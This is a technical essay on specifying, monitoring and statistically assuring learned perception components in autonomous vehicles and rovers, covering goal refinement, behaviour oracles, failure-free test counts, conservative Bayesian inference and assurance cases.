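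The objection to narrowing the domain is that it is too easy. Bennaceur and colleagues can't guarantee that their cycle of testing and repair ever ends, because each repair may cause new failures, but a team that is free to narrow the domain can always end it. In the extreme case, the team assumes that nobody ever crosses the road, and the car then meets its braking requirement without any detector.

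*Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten articles about tools that use the text of patient records to support clinical decisions. In some cases, developers had trained a model to predict whatever their data contained, although the clinical goal called for a different prediction. They then justified continuing by appealing to other goals, and imprecise descriptions of what the model predicted obscured the mismatch. The substitute goals may have been worthwhile, but a hospital that wanted to meet the original goal could end up with a tool that doesn't serve it. The review is too small to show how common this is.

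*Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) helps to separate honest narrowing from this kind of substitution. It lists ways to resolve an obstacle, including weakening the goal and changing the domain, by which it means changing the world. In its example, ambulance crews sometimes sent a different ambulance from the one the dispatching system had chosen, which they could do because the orders printed at the station gave the location of the incident. The remedy is to show the location only on a terminal inside the chosen ambulance. In REAL, revising the domain may change only its description. If the new description says "there is no thick fog", some agent still has to make that true, for instance by keeping the car parked when there is fog.

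If analysts weaken a goal instead, van Lamsweerde and Letier require them to carry the change through the rest of the graph. For fog, the weakened goal might be:

Crossing ∧ ¬ThickFog ⇒ Brake

The parent goal, that pedestrians cross safely, no longer follows. Analysts can weaken it too, to "pedestrians cross safely except in thick fog", and ask the people affected whether they accept that. Or they can add a goal that protects pedestrians in another way:

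ThickFog ⇒ CarStationary

Van Lamsweerde and Letier call adding such a goal "strong mitigation" because it preserves the parent goal even though the original subgoal fails. In their mine example, the miners' alarm serves this purpose when water comes in faster than the pump can remove it.

Either way, someone or something has to recognise thick fog, and the car may be unable to. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives the example of a vehicle that isn't designed to operate in smoke and has no sensor to detect it, so another agent has to keep the vehicle away from smoke.

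A limit that depends on the driver taking over works only if the warning comes early enough for the driver to react. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, one of them fatal. The system relies only on cameras and is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the warning system might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. When NHTSA published this account in March 2026, it moved the investigation to a more detailed stage and had not reached a final conclusion.

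For the braking system, excluding 50% fog after the first tests would have been a mistake, because fine-tuning later fixed the failure, at least in simulation. One detector's failure is therefore weak evidence that the conditions are too hard. Engineers could show the same images to people, as Hu and colleagues did for cars. If neither people nor a different kind of sensor can find the child, the case for excluding that density of fog is much stronger. A company might still reasonably exclude lighter fog because the repair would cost too much, as long as it says so and the car isn't driven on foggy days.

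Excluding children from the domain of a car on public roads is much harder to defend. Children cross roads, and neither the manufacturer nor the driver can prevent it. The car also couldn't recognise that it had left its domain without detecting the child. The fog exclusion avoids this circularity because a car can measure fog without detecting pedestrians. The children and their parents, who would bear the risk, also have no say in the design.

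The same exclusion can be reasonable for an automated truck in a fenced container port, which may never meet a child because guards at the gate turn children away. The guards are agents with their own goal, and an analyst can ask how often a child gets past them.

Some failures involving children on public roads justify a narrower goal for the detector. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car loses 20 km/h every second under braking, it needs more than 17 metres to stop, so even a perfect detector couldn't prevent the collision. Analysts can reasonably exempt the detector from such cases, but not the car as a whole, because at 20 km/h it would stop in less than 3 metres, leaving almost a second to detect the child and start braking. They should therefore assign the goal of protecting that child to whichever agent controls the car's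 speed near parked vans.

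## Checking goals while the system runs

The software can evaluate the goal graph while it runs and change its behaviour when a goal is at risk, rather than relying on the driver to notice thick fog.

### One run instead of all runs

Entailment, the design-time test, covers all possible runs of the system, while run-time goal satisfaction concerns whether a goal holds in a single run, given what has happened so far.

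Passing the entailment test doesn't imply passing the run-time check, or vice versa. The Warsaw design passed the entailment test because of a false assumption about the wheels. A run-time check could have exposed that assumption, provided the plane had a second way to detect that it was moving. A year without a violation doesn't show that a refinement is complete, because the situation that needs the missing subgoal may not have come up yet.

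How soon a monitor can reach a verdict depends on the form of the goal. For the ambulance goal, the monitor reaches one within 14 minutes of the report. For the train doors, a monitor can detect a violation as it happens, but it can't confirm the goal until the run is over. If a goal requires something to happen but sets no deadline, a monitor can confirm the goal but never detect a violation.

### The missing labels

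The braking controller's requirement is easy to monitor because a log can record every report the controller receives and every brake command it issues. Checking the detector's goal would require a reliable way to tell whether somebody is crossing, and a car that had one wouldn't need the detector. When the detector misses a child, the log contains no report and no brake command, just as it would on an empty road.

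The software can sometimes identify a missed detection afterwards. If the detector first reports a child at 15 metres, the child was probably already there at 40 metres, and the software could mark the earlier frames as misses. This helps engineers estimate a miss rate, but it comes too late to help that child, and it leaves out pedestrians whom the detector never reports.

*Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) gives a goal model for a small rover. If the detector reports a person, the rover must sound a buzzer and turn its lights yellow. If it reports no one, the lights must be green. If the detector misses a person, the rover can drive towards them with its lights green and still fully satisfy this part of the model. A useful monitor therefore needs evidence about the detector's reliability from a source other than the detector's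 own reports.

### A goal model inside a control loop

A self-adaptive system adjusts itself to keep meeting its goals when conditions change in ways that engineers could hardly have dealt with beforehand. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes the usual structure, in which a managed system does the work and a managing system adjusts it through a loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, and the knowledge these steps share).

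In *MoDALAS* (2021, extended in 2023), Langford, Chan and colleagues put a KAOS goal model inside this loop. They built it into the software of a 1.1-metre-long rover and worked through construction-site scenarios. Each goal has a utility function that turns current readings into a score between 0 and 1. Most of these functions are simple tests, such as whether the rover is at least 0.8 metres from any object. The software combines the utility functions into one logical expression for the whole goal model.

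The evidence about the detector comes from a behaviour oracle, a second trained network that receives the same camera images. It predicts how much the current conditions reduce the detector's recall, and its answer determines whether one of two obstacles holds:

| Oracle's output | Predicted loss of recall | Obstacle | What the rover must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 5% | None | Carry on as normal |
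| 1 | 5% to 10% | The detector is degraded | Slow down and keep further from objects |
| 2 | Over 10% | The detector is compromised | Carry out a fail-safe procedure, such as stopping |

In the first scenario, a dump truck raises a cloud of dust as the rover approaches a worker:

1. Monitor: the oracle receives a dusty image, and its output changes from 0 to 1.
2. Analyse: the change triggers a fresh evaluation of the goal model. The "degraded" obstacle now holds, but the rover isn't yet doing what the model requires in response, so the expression is false. The software looks up a stored tactic that matches this obstacle.
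3. Plan: the software translates the tactic into settings for this particular vehicle, a lower maximum speed and a larger minimum distance from objects.
4. Execute: the software applies the settings when it is safe to do so. It wouldn't halt the rover in the middle of a fast turn, for example.

Once the rover has slowed down, the expression is true again, even though the detector is as degraded as before. A satisfied goal model therefore means that the rover is behaving as the model prescribes for the conditions the oracle reports, not that the rover has detected the worker.

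In the second scenario, sunlight reflected from a parked vehicle's windscreen blinds the cameras. The oracle's output changes to 2 and the rover stops. It then can't drive out of the glare, so it has to wait for the sun or the clouds to move. On a construction site this causes some delay, but a car that stopped on a motorway for the same reason would create a new danger.

In the third scenario, the rover narrowly misses two goals. For enough braking power, it should have a friction reading of 2 newtons and a tyre pressure of 221 kilopascals. Its readings are slightly lower, so the strict model fails and would trigger a response such as alerting a supervisor. Langford and colleagues then relax both goals. The friction score falls gradually from 1 at 2 newtons to 0 at 1.5, and the pressure score reaches 0 at 14 kilopascals above or below 221. The readings now score 0.80 and 0.95. The parent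 goal passes because it takes the lower score, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5.

A score of 0.80 means that the reading is a fifth of the way from the ideal to the limit; it is not a probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the relaxed goal is equivalent to an ordinary goal with wider limits, namely friction of at least 1.75 newtons and pressure within 7 kilopascals of 221. Somebody still has to show that the rover can brake safely at those limits.

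All three scenarios demonstrate the mechanism. Langford and colleagues don't count collisions or near misses with and without the loop, so the scenarios can't show how much safer the loop makes the rover.

### Training a behaviour oracle

The oracle gets around the lack of labels by using them before the system runs. Langford's method, called Enlil, works like this:

1. Engineers choose a condition that they can simulate, such as rainfall, and describe it by a few parameters, such as density and angle.
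2. A search program adds many versions of the condition to labelled images and measures how far the detector's recall falls. It favours versions that differ from those it has already found, and collects equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones.
3. A network learns to predict the parameters and the effect on the detector from the altered image alone.

The search in the second step matters because random sampling can produce very few examples of the cases engineers most need. For lens flare on images from Waymo, a self-driving car company, the search program took 1,409 attempts to produce a balanced set of 1,200 versions. Langford estimates that random sampling would have needed about 24,000.

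Langford tested oracles on two public sets of driving images, KITTI and Waymo. This experiment used different categories from the rover's. A condition counted as generally harmful if it reduced overall recall by more than 5%, and as harmful to pedestrians if it reduced recall for pedestrians by more than 1% without being generally harmful. The table gives the share of each category that the oracles classified correctly, using the largest training sets:

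| Condition | Images | Generally harmful | Harmful to pedestrians | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | KITTI | 98.5% | 90.1% | 76.4% |
| Fog | Waymo | 97.8% | 81.1% | 76.4% |
| Lens flare | KITTI | 85.0% | 75.3% | 84.5% |
| Lens flare | Waymo | 80.4% | 40.3% | 80.3% |
| Raindrop on the lens | KITTI | 89.3% | 79.2% | 88.3% |
| Raindrop on the lens | Waymo | 77.0% | 52.8% | 88.4% |
| Rainfall | KITTI | 89.7% | 73.3% | 27.3% |
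| Rainfall | Waymo | 82.1% | 60.7% | 36.0% |

In all eight cases, oracles trained on these sets had higher average accuracy than oracles trained on random samples, but some still made many mistakes. The KITTI rainfall oracle raised a false alarm for 73% of harmless rain. The Waymo lens-flare oracle correctly classified only 40% of the flares that affected pedestrians. Some of the other 60% may still have led to an alarm, because the oracle could have classified them as generally harmful, but Langford doesn't report how many.

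The weather in these tests was also simulated. Langford's evidence from real weather is two photographs with raindrops on the lens, both of which the oracle flagged.

Even a perfect oracle of this kind would have two limitations. It predicts the detector's average performance in a type of weather, so it can't show that the detector is missing a particular child. It also predicts the loss relative to clear weather, where the detector may already perform poorly. Langford's KITTI detector found only 70% of pedestrians and cyclists in the original images, so a prediction of "little impact" would mean that it still misses about three in ten.

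### Anunnaki and later systems

MoDALAS can slow or stop the rover, but it can't improve the detector. Langford, Zilberman and Cheng, in *Anunnaki* (2024), split the framework into independent services, so that engineers can add or replace an oracle without rebuilding the rest, and demonstrated it on a rover and a drone. An earlier version in Langford's dissertation can also replace the detector with one trained for the current conditions. Langford measured performance by F-score, which combines precision and recall:

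| Conditions | Original detector | Specially trained detector | Accuracy of the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.8% | – | – |
| Random changes in colour and brightness | 2% | 60.7% | 83% |
| Random raindrops on the lens | 5% | 87% | 87% |

The specially trained detectors are far better in bad conditions, but caution is still needed after switching to one. Langford calls a detector compromised if its F-score has fallen by more than 10%, and the F-score of the detector for unusual lighting is still down by much more than that.

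In the demonstration, dim light caused the detector to miss two people in front of the rover. The oracle reported that the detector was degraded, and the software switched the rover to manual control and emailed the user. Switching to manual control is safe only if the rover stops when nobody is driving it, because a driver is unlikely to respond to an email in time.

Betty Cheng supervised this research at Michigan State University. The 2025 papers in Cheng's *Curriculum Vitae* include a method for attacking object detectors and a framework for testing self-driving cars in varied traffic. Both are ways to look for failures before a system is in use.

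Other groups have changed the loop itself. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) concerns cheap vehicles that estimate their own movement from camera images. A separate managing program adds too much delay on such hardware, so the vehicle runs the loop's four steps inside its ordinary control cycle. This loses the modularity that is one of Anunnaki's main attractions. Delay matters even more for a car, which travels 7 metres in half a second at 50 km/h.

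*Agentic Generation and Evolution of Knowledge Models* (2026) proposes using a language model to decide what to observe. An agent built on the model would turn the requirements and environment assumptions into a monitoring plan, and conventional rules would then check the observations. This keeps the language model out of the final check, but if the agent misread a requirement, the rules would check the wrong thing. The paper gives no test results for this use.

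### Monitoring how often obstacles occur

A behaviour oracle addresses current conditions. Cailliau extends probabilistic obstacle analysis to check, over a longer period, whether experts' design-time estimates are still right. The software monitors the obstacles, estimates from its observations how often each occurs, and bounds the error in these estimates. It can then deploy the countermeasures that best restore the high-level goals.

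In the ambulance model, the earlier calculation put the top goal at 0.928, assuming that 2% of mobilized ambulances get stuck in traffic. If 10 of the next 200 get stuck, the observed rate is 5%, which lowers the top goal to 0.900 in the same calculation. With only 200 cases, the true rate could be between about 2.4% and 9%, but even the lower figure is worse than the assumed 2%. The service might respond by stationing ambulances closer to the congested area.

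This works because dispatchers can find out whether an ambulance is stuck. A car can also count foggy days and replace an outdated estimate of how common fog is. It can't directly measure how often its detector misses children, which is the rate that matters most. Cailliau's approach can track how common a condition is, and a behaviour oracle can predict how that condition affects the detector, so the two are complementary.

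### Who checks the oracle?

The oracle is also a learned component. Its goal is for its output to match the real effect of the conditions on the detector, and no label is available at run time to check that either. A third network could monitor the oracle, but if a learned component is trustworthy only when something else monitors it, that network would need a monitor too, and so on without end.

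The chain can end at a component whose error rate engineers have measured in advance, if the system's target tolerates that rate. If the oracle is that component, it needs a quantified requirement but no monitor of its own. Engineers could treat the detector the same way, so adding an oracle is worthwhile only if its requirement is easier to meet than the detector's. There are three reasons to think it might be, and each depends on an assumption.

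Recognising thick fog should be easier than finding a child in it. This helps only if the conditions the oracle recognises account for most of the detector's failures. In the REAL experiments, the car also failed to brake for children in clear weather, when a fog oracle would raise no alarm. The oracle must also be good at its supposedly simple task, and Langford's results for rainfall show that this isn't guaranteed.

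The oracle may also make mistakes at different times from the detector, which would make it a useful backup. But both receive the same image, and Langford's detector and oracle both use a type of network called ResNet, so real fog that looks unlike the simulated fog could mislead both at once. A separate instrument that measures visibility would be a better safeguard than a second network that uses the same camera.

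The third reason is that a cautious fallback makes some mistakes do little harm. If the rover slows down unnecessarily, it loses a little time. But the fallback must be safe in whatever situation triggers it, and the alarm must come early enough. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes an aircraft system that meets both conditions more convincingly than a stopped car does. It monitors the plane's position, speed and orientation relative to the terrain. If the plane is about to hit the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, levels the wings and pulls up hard. Engineers can specify the flight path prediction with ordinary physics, so they can check this monitor by conventional methods, which isn't possible for a monitor that has to detect a child through a camera.

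Measured error rates can also go out of date. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* discusses systems that monitor the condition of human operators and decide when to assist them. It recommends testing whether such a monitor can detect that its evidence is deteriorating, and setting limits in advance on what it may do when that happens. It also recommends comparing adaptation with doing nothing, a comparison missing from the MoDALAS scenarios.

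### An error budget for the oracle

Under the budget worked out earlier, the pedestrian detector may miss at most 9 encounters in 100,000, but it misses about 35 of the 100 hard ones. Suppose the team adds an oracle that is meant to raise an alarm in hard conditions. It fails to raise one in 10% of hard encounters (its missed-alarm rate) and raises one in 5% of easy encounters (its false-alarm rate). After an alarm, the car slows down enough to stop in time for anyone.

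The car now fails only if the encounter is hard, the oracle gives no alarm and the detector misses the pedestrian:

0.001 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 3.5 in 100,000

This is within budget. The oracle could even miss 26% of hard encounters, since 0.001 × 0.26 × 0.35 is about 9 in 100,000. A mediocre oracle would be enough, as long as the assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Missed encounters per 100,000 |
|---|---|
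| No oracle | 35 |
| Oracle and detector fail independently within hard encounters; slowing down always works | 3.5 |
| The same, but slowing down fails to help in one case in ten | 6.6 |
| Slowing down always works, but the detector misses every pedestrian when the oracle gives no alarm | 10 |

In the last row, the oracle's missed-alarm rate is still 10% and the detector still misses 35% of hard encounters. The car goes over budget only because the two fail together. Measuring each network separately would not reveal this, so the team has to run both on the same labelled encounters and count how often the detector misses a pedestrian while the oracle gives no alarm.

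False alarms are the harder problem. Of 100,000 encounters, 100 are hard and lead to 90 justified alarms. The other 99,900 lead to about 5,000 false alarms, so 98% of all alarms are false. A driver whose car slows down for no visible reason in one out of twenty encounters may well switch the oracle off, and it would then miss every hard encounter. For at least half the alarms to be justified, the false-alarm rate must not exceed 0.09%, or about one in 1,100 easy encounters. Langford's figures can't show whether an oracle would meet that limit on clear days, because all the test images had simulated weather added.

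## How much evidence a quantified requirement needs

Under the budget worked out earlier, the pedestrian detector may miss at most 9 encounters in 100,000. This is a required probability, and analysts can set it before any detector exists. Suppose a team then tests a detector on 5,000 encounters and finds no misses. The team's estimate of the miss rate is zero, but it can't be very confident in that estimate. A detector that misses 35 encounters in 100,000, nearly four times the budget, would have no misses in such a test about 17% of the time. More testing raises confidence, even if the estimate stays at zero.

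### Counting failure-free encounters

Suppose that a detector misses a share p of all encounters and that each encounter is an independent trial. The probability that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants n to be large enough that a detector right at the limit has only a 5% chance of getting through:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a limit of 9 in 100,000, the team needs 33,285 encounters without a miss.

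The "95% confidence" of such a test means that a detector that breaks the limit will pass at most 5% of the time. A detector that has passed isn't necessarily 95% likely to meet the limit, because that also depends on how likely it was to meet the limit before the test.

If the team is willing to accept some misses, it needs more encounters for the same confidence:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed |
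|---|---|
| 0 | 33,300 |
| 1 | 52,700 |
| 2 | 70,000 |
| 5 | 116,800 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it aims for the first row and moves to the second after a single miss, a detector whose true miss rate is at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The test in the first row is the shortest, but it also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses only 3 encounters in 100,000, a third of what the budget allows, would fail that test 63% of the time and the test in the last row 14% of the time. A developer who expects to meet the limit comfortably may therefore prefer the longer test.

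### When the test doesn't match the road

The calculation assumes that the test encounters are a random sample of those the car will have in use. In the earlier example, one encounter in 1,000 was hard, and the detector missed about 35% of the hard ones. A random sample of 33,285 encounters would contain about 33 hard ones, and the detector would miss about 12 of them and fail. If the team filmed mostly in good weather, so that only one test encounter in 10,000 was hard, the same detector would pass 31% of the time.

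Many teams do the opposite and fill their test sets with fog and darkness. That is a good way to find faults, but the share of misses in such a set doesn't estimate the miss rate on the road. The team can correct for this by testing hard and easy encounters separately and weighting each result by how common the encounters are. Suppose each group may contribute half of the allowed misses. The detector may then miss at most 4.5% of hard encounters, and 66 hard encounters without a miss are enough to show this. It may miss at most about 4.5 in 100,000 easy encounters, and showing this takes about 66,500 encounters without a miss. Once somebody has collected the rare conditions, testing them takes little effort, and nearly all the effort goes into the routine encounters.

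The weights are assumptions about the environment. If hard encounters are twice as common as the team thinks, the detector is allowed to miss at most 2.25% of them.

Related trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Ten frames of one pedestrian do not count as ten independent trials, and a hundred encounters on one foggy drive may not count as a hundred. In the extreme case, if all encounters on a drive succeed or fail together, 333 drives with 100 encounters each count as only 333 trials. Even with no misses, those drives would show only that the miss rate is below about 900 in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit.

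There is some evidence that misses cluster. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's defence laboratory, looked at published results for programs that follow pedestrians through video. The best program found 75.6% of people's appearances in the frames and missed about 24%, but it lost 21.9% of the people for most of the time they were in view. If the misses had been independent from frame to frame, it would have lost almost nobody for that long. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on any reliability gained by looking at several images.

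Retraining is a more basic difficulty, since a retrained model may fail on inputs that the old one handled. Bloomfield and colleagues say that test results support a reliability claim only for the tested version of the software. For conventional software, developers might be able to reuse some earlier evidence by modelling how reliability grows between versions, although Bloomfield and colleagues would still want road tests of each version. They think such reuse is probably infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain the effects of a change to the component. A company that updates its detector every month would then need 33,285 new results a month. It could run the new version on old recordings, but only if the developers had not used those recordings to improve it.

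Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If a team tests ten successive detectors, each exactly at the limit and each on fresh data, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

### The limits of testing

A limit of 9 in 100,000 is modest enough for a company to test by running the detector on recordings from human-driven cars and paying people to label them. Limits for whole vehicles are often much stricter. The lane-centring study described earlier started from a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing by testing alone that a vehicle meets this limit would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for 34 years.

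Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't quantify reliability at such levels because they would require far too much testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini examined the alternatives, including reliability growth models, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining these kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not enough to reach the levels required.

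Goal refinement can divide a strict target between two parts that back each other up, but this makes the leaves of the goal graph testable only by moving the untestable part into an assumption about how they combine. Suppose each part fails at most once in 10,000 hours. The team can show this with 30,000 failure-free hours for each, and if the parts fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁸. But testing whether they fail independently means measuring how often they fail together, which takes 300 million hours again. For much the same reason, Butler and Finelli rejected the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

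*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design that avoids this assumption. It pairs an ordinary channel with a second channel so simple that it may contain no faults at all. If the second channel is free of faults, the two can't fail together. If it does have faults, the argument pessimistically assumes that it fails whenever the first one does. The probability that both fail is then at most

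P(first channel fails) × P(second channel has a fault)

If the first channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and the second has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million, plus an allowance for any doubt that affects both figures. A learned detector could be the first channel but not the second, because it is known to make mistakes. For pedestrian detection, it is difficult to find a second channel that is simple enough to be free of faults but can still recognise a child.

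Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Because quantification isn't always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. His advice seems to apply to the pedestrian detector's limit.

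Road data from around 2020 could fall far short of the evidence needed for a whole vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues considered a car whose automation had disengaged 110 times in 1.4 million miles. Their example of a feasible claim was that the car would have at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The rate for conventional cars in the United States was about 2 per million miles. The claim is so weak because the records don't show how many disengagements would have ended in a crash, and the cautious assumption is that most would have.

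### Belief before the test

The Bayesian reply is that testing doesn't have to do all the work. Engineers usually have some reason to trust a component before the final test, such as the quality of its training data, and Bayes' rule combines that belief with the results. Let X be the unknown failure rate, F the distribution that describes the engineers' belief about it, and k the number of failures in n trials. Then

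Pr(X ≤ p | k, n) = ∫₀ᵖ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x)

Nobody can honestly specify the whole of F. An engineer might say only "I am 90% sure that the rate is below some low value ε". Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every distribution that fits such a statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence. For a test without failures, the worst case puts the engineer's 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above the limit p. If θ is the engineer's prior confidence, the confidence after the test is

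θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the pedestrian detector, let ε be a tenth of the limit, or 0.9 misses in 100,000 encounters. To be 95% sure that the detector meets its limit, the team then needs:

| Prior confidence that the rate is below a tenth of the limit | Failure-free encounters |
|---|---|
| 10% | 63,500 |
| 50% | 36,300 |
| 90% | 9,200 |

A strong prior belief cuts the testing by almost three quarters from the original 33,285. A weak one nearly doubles the original figure, because the Bayesian question of whether this detector is good enough is harder to answer than the one an ordinary test addresses. An engineer who starts out 95% sure that the detector is good enough needs no testing, so that belief needs evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call combining development evidence with trials extremely important and technically challenging.

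Even 95% confidence may be much too low. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, analysed what follows when an expert believes a claim about a failure probability with less than full certainty. Suppose the expert is 95% sure that the detector misses at most 9 encounters in 100,000 and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. In the worst case, it then misses everybody. The expert's probability of a miss in the next encounter could therefore be as high as

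0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00009 ≈ 5%

which is more than 500 times the budget. That worst case is far-fetched for a detector that has passed thousands of tests, but the calculation shows why nobody should feed 9 in 100,000 into the goal graph as if it were certain. The remaining 5% of doubt has to go somewhere.

### Experts' uncertainty in the goal graph

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde include that doubt in their 2015 method. They distinguish physical uncertainty, such as the chance that a smoke detector is broken, from knowledge uncertainty, which is an expert's doubt about what that chance is. Engineers reduce physical uncertainty by changing the system, for instance by adding a second detector, and reduce knowledge uncertainty by learning more.

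Their example is a fire alarm that must get people out of a building within five minutes in at least 98% of fires. Instead of one probability for each obstacle, an expert gives three: a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 10% chance that the truth lies below the low one and a 10% chance that it lies above the high one. For a broken smoke detector, one expert gives 2.4%, 2.7% and 3.0%, and another gives 2.1%, 2.4% and 2.7%. The method then works as follows:

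1. It asks the experts about quantities whose true values are known, and gives more weight to experts who get close and whose ranges are narrow.
2. It merges their estimates into one distribution for each obstacle.
3. It draws one value at random from each distribution and calculates the probability that the top goal holds. For the subgoal of noticing a fire by its heat, one such draw gives 98.2%.
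4. It repeats the draw many times and collects the results.

For the fire alarm, the results lie between 80% and 90%, with a peak around 85%. The experts' uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, because even the best result is far below 98%. The building needs a better alarm system, and asking more experts first would be a waste of time. If the results had ranged from 95% to 99%, more information might have changed the decision.

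The expert weights from the first step are less reliable than they look, because three known quantities are hardly enough to distinguish a good expert from a poor one. The known rate of broken temperature sensors, for example, was 4.4%. One expert's range of 4.1% to 5.2% included it, while the other's range of 2.3% to 2.8% was well below it. Yet the two received similar weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

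A bias that all the experts share is worse, because no weighting can remove it. In the Brussels ambulance study, records showed that 50% of allocated ambulances were not at their station. The five paramedics' most likely values were 30%, 40%, 15%, 40% and 4%, all too low. The published data are fictitious, though Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call them realistic. The third step can also hide a shared bias. If it draws each obstacle's value separately, high and low errors tend to cancel out across 47 obstacles, and the range for the top goal comes out too narrow, because experts who are optimistic about one obstacle may well be optimistic about the others.

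Cailliau and van Lamsweerde summarize the results with two numbers. "Violation uncertainty" is the probability that the goal misses its required rate, which is 100% for the fire alarm. "Uncertainty spread" is the typical distance of the results below the required rate, calculated as a root mean square. The second name is misleading, because an expert who was certain of 85% would still produce a spread of 13 points against a requirement of 98%.

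This affects their conclusion that additional experts reduced uncertainty in the Brussels study, where the spread fell from 0.947 with one paramedic to 0.919 with all five. Since the required rate was 0.95, a spread of 0.947 means that the first paramedic's estimates put the top goal's rate below 1% on average. A spread of 0.919 puts the average between about 3% and 6%. Adding the other four paramedics raised the forecast, but the spread doesn't show whether it also made the forecast more certain.

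The method would suit the braking system if test results replaced expert judgement wherever possible. The distribution for the detector's miss rate could come from the failure-free encounters, and the distribution for fog from weather records. Experts would estimate only the quantities that nobody can count.

### From goals to claims

An assurance case combines the numbers and the reasons for trusting them in one argument. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) defines it as a claim about a property of a system, for example that it is acceptably safe in a given setting, with the arguments and evidence that support the claim. An assurance case looks much like a goal graph, with a broad statement at the top and narrower ones below. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw such arguments, calls these statements goals.

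A KAOS goal prescribes what a system should do, rather than asserting what it does, as a claim would. "The detector shall miss at most 9 encounters in 100,000" can be a good goal even if every existing detector violates it. "Version 3 of the detector misses at most 9 encounters in 100,000 on UK roads in daylight" is a claim, and it is false if the detector misses more. Analysts can weaken or reject a goal because stakeholders want something else, but negotiation can't make a claim true.

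Much of a goal graph still carries over:

| Goal graph | Assurance case |
|---|---|
| A goal | A claim that this system satisfies the goal |
| A refinement | An argument, with a further claim that the subgoals are sufficient |
| A domain property or environment assumption | A claim that needs its own evidence, or an openly stated assumption |
| An obstacle | A possible reason why the claim is false |
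| No counterpart | Claims that the evidence is relevant and trustworthy |

Adelard's 2021 templates call the further claim in the second row a "side claim". A formal proof that a refinement is complete is good evidence for that claim. Such a proof was available for the Warsaw design, but an assurance case would have failed at the third row, which requires evidence that a plane's wheels always turn when it is moving on the runway.

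The last row is the biggest difference. Suppose the test shows no misses in 33,285 encounters, but the labellers overlooked the same children as the detector. Nothing in the goal graph has gone wrong, since the graph contains no goals for labellers. Bloomfield and colleagues would treat this as a "defeater", a reason to doubt the argument. They distinguish a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe that the claim is false, from an undercutting one, which only removes the support for it. Poor labels undercut the claim even if the detector is excellent, whereas a video of the car failing to detect a child would rebut it.

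### A stop-sign detector from requirement to test

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out a method for building this kind of argument for a learned component. The method, AMLAS, has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each has a template for the matching part of the argument. Their running example is a component that must find stop signs:

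| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Obey all traffic signs |
| Component | Detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres; report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames; place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Trained model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, and the same in all stated conditions of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damaged signs |
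| Data | Images like those from the vehicle's camera; signs found on UK roads; boxes that enclose the whole sign; equal numbers of each sign; every viable combination of conditions |

To get from the first row to the second, the team would ask how many stop signs a careful human driver misses per 1,000 miles and how many the car will pass in that distance. These two numbers give an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the software that interprets the detections then determine how many frames the component may get wrong. Paterson and colleagues describe these steps but don't give the figures, so readers can't check where 95% comes from. If it is an average over all frames, a detector could meet it while missing one sign in 20 completely.

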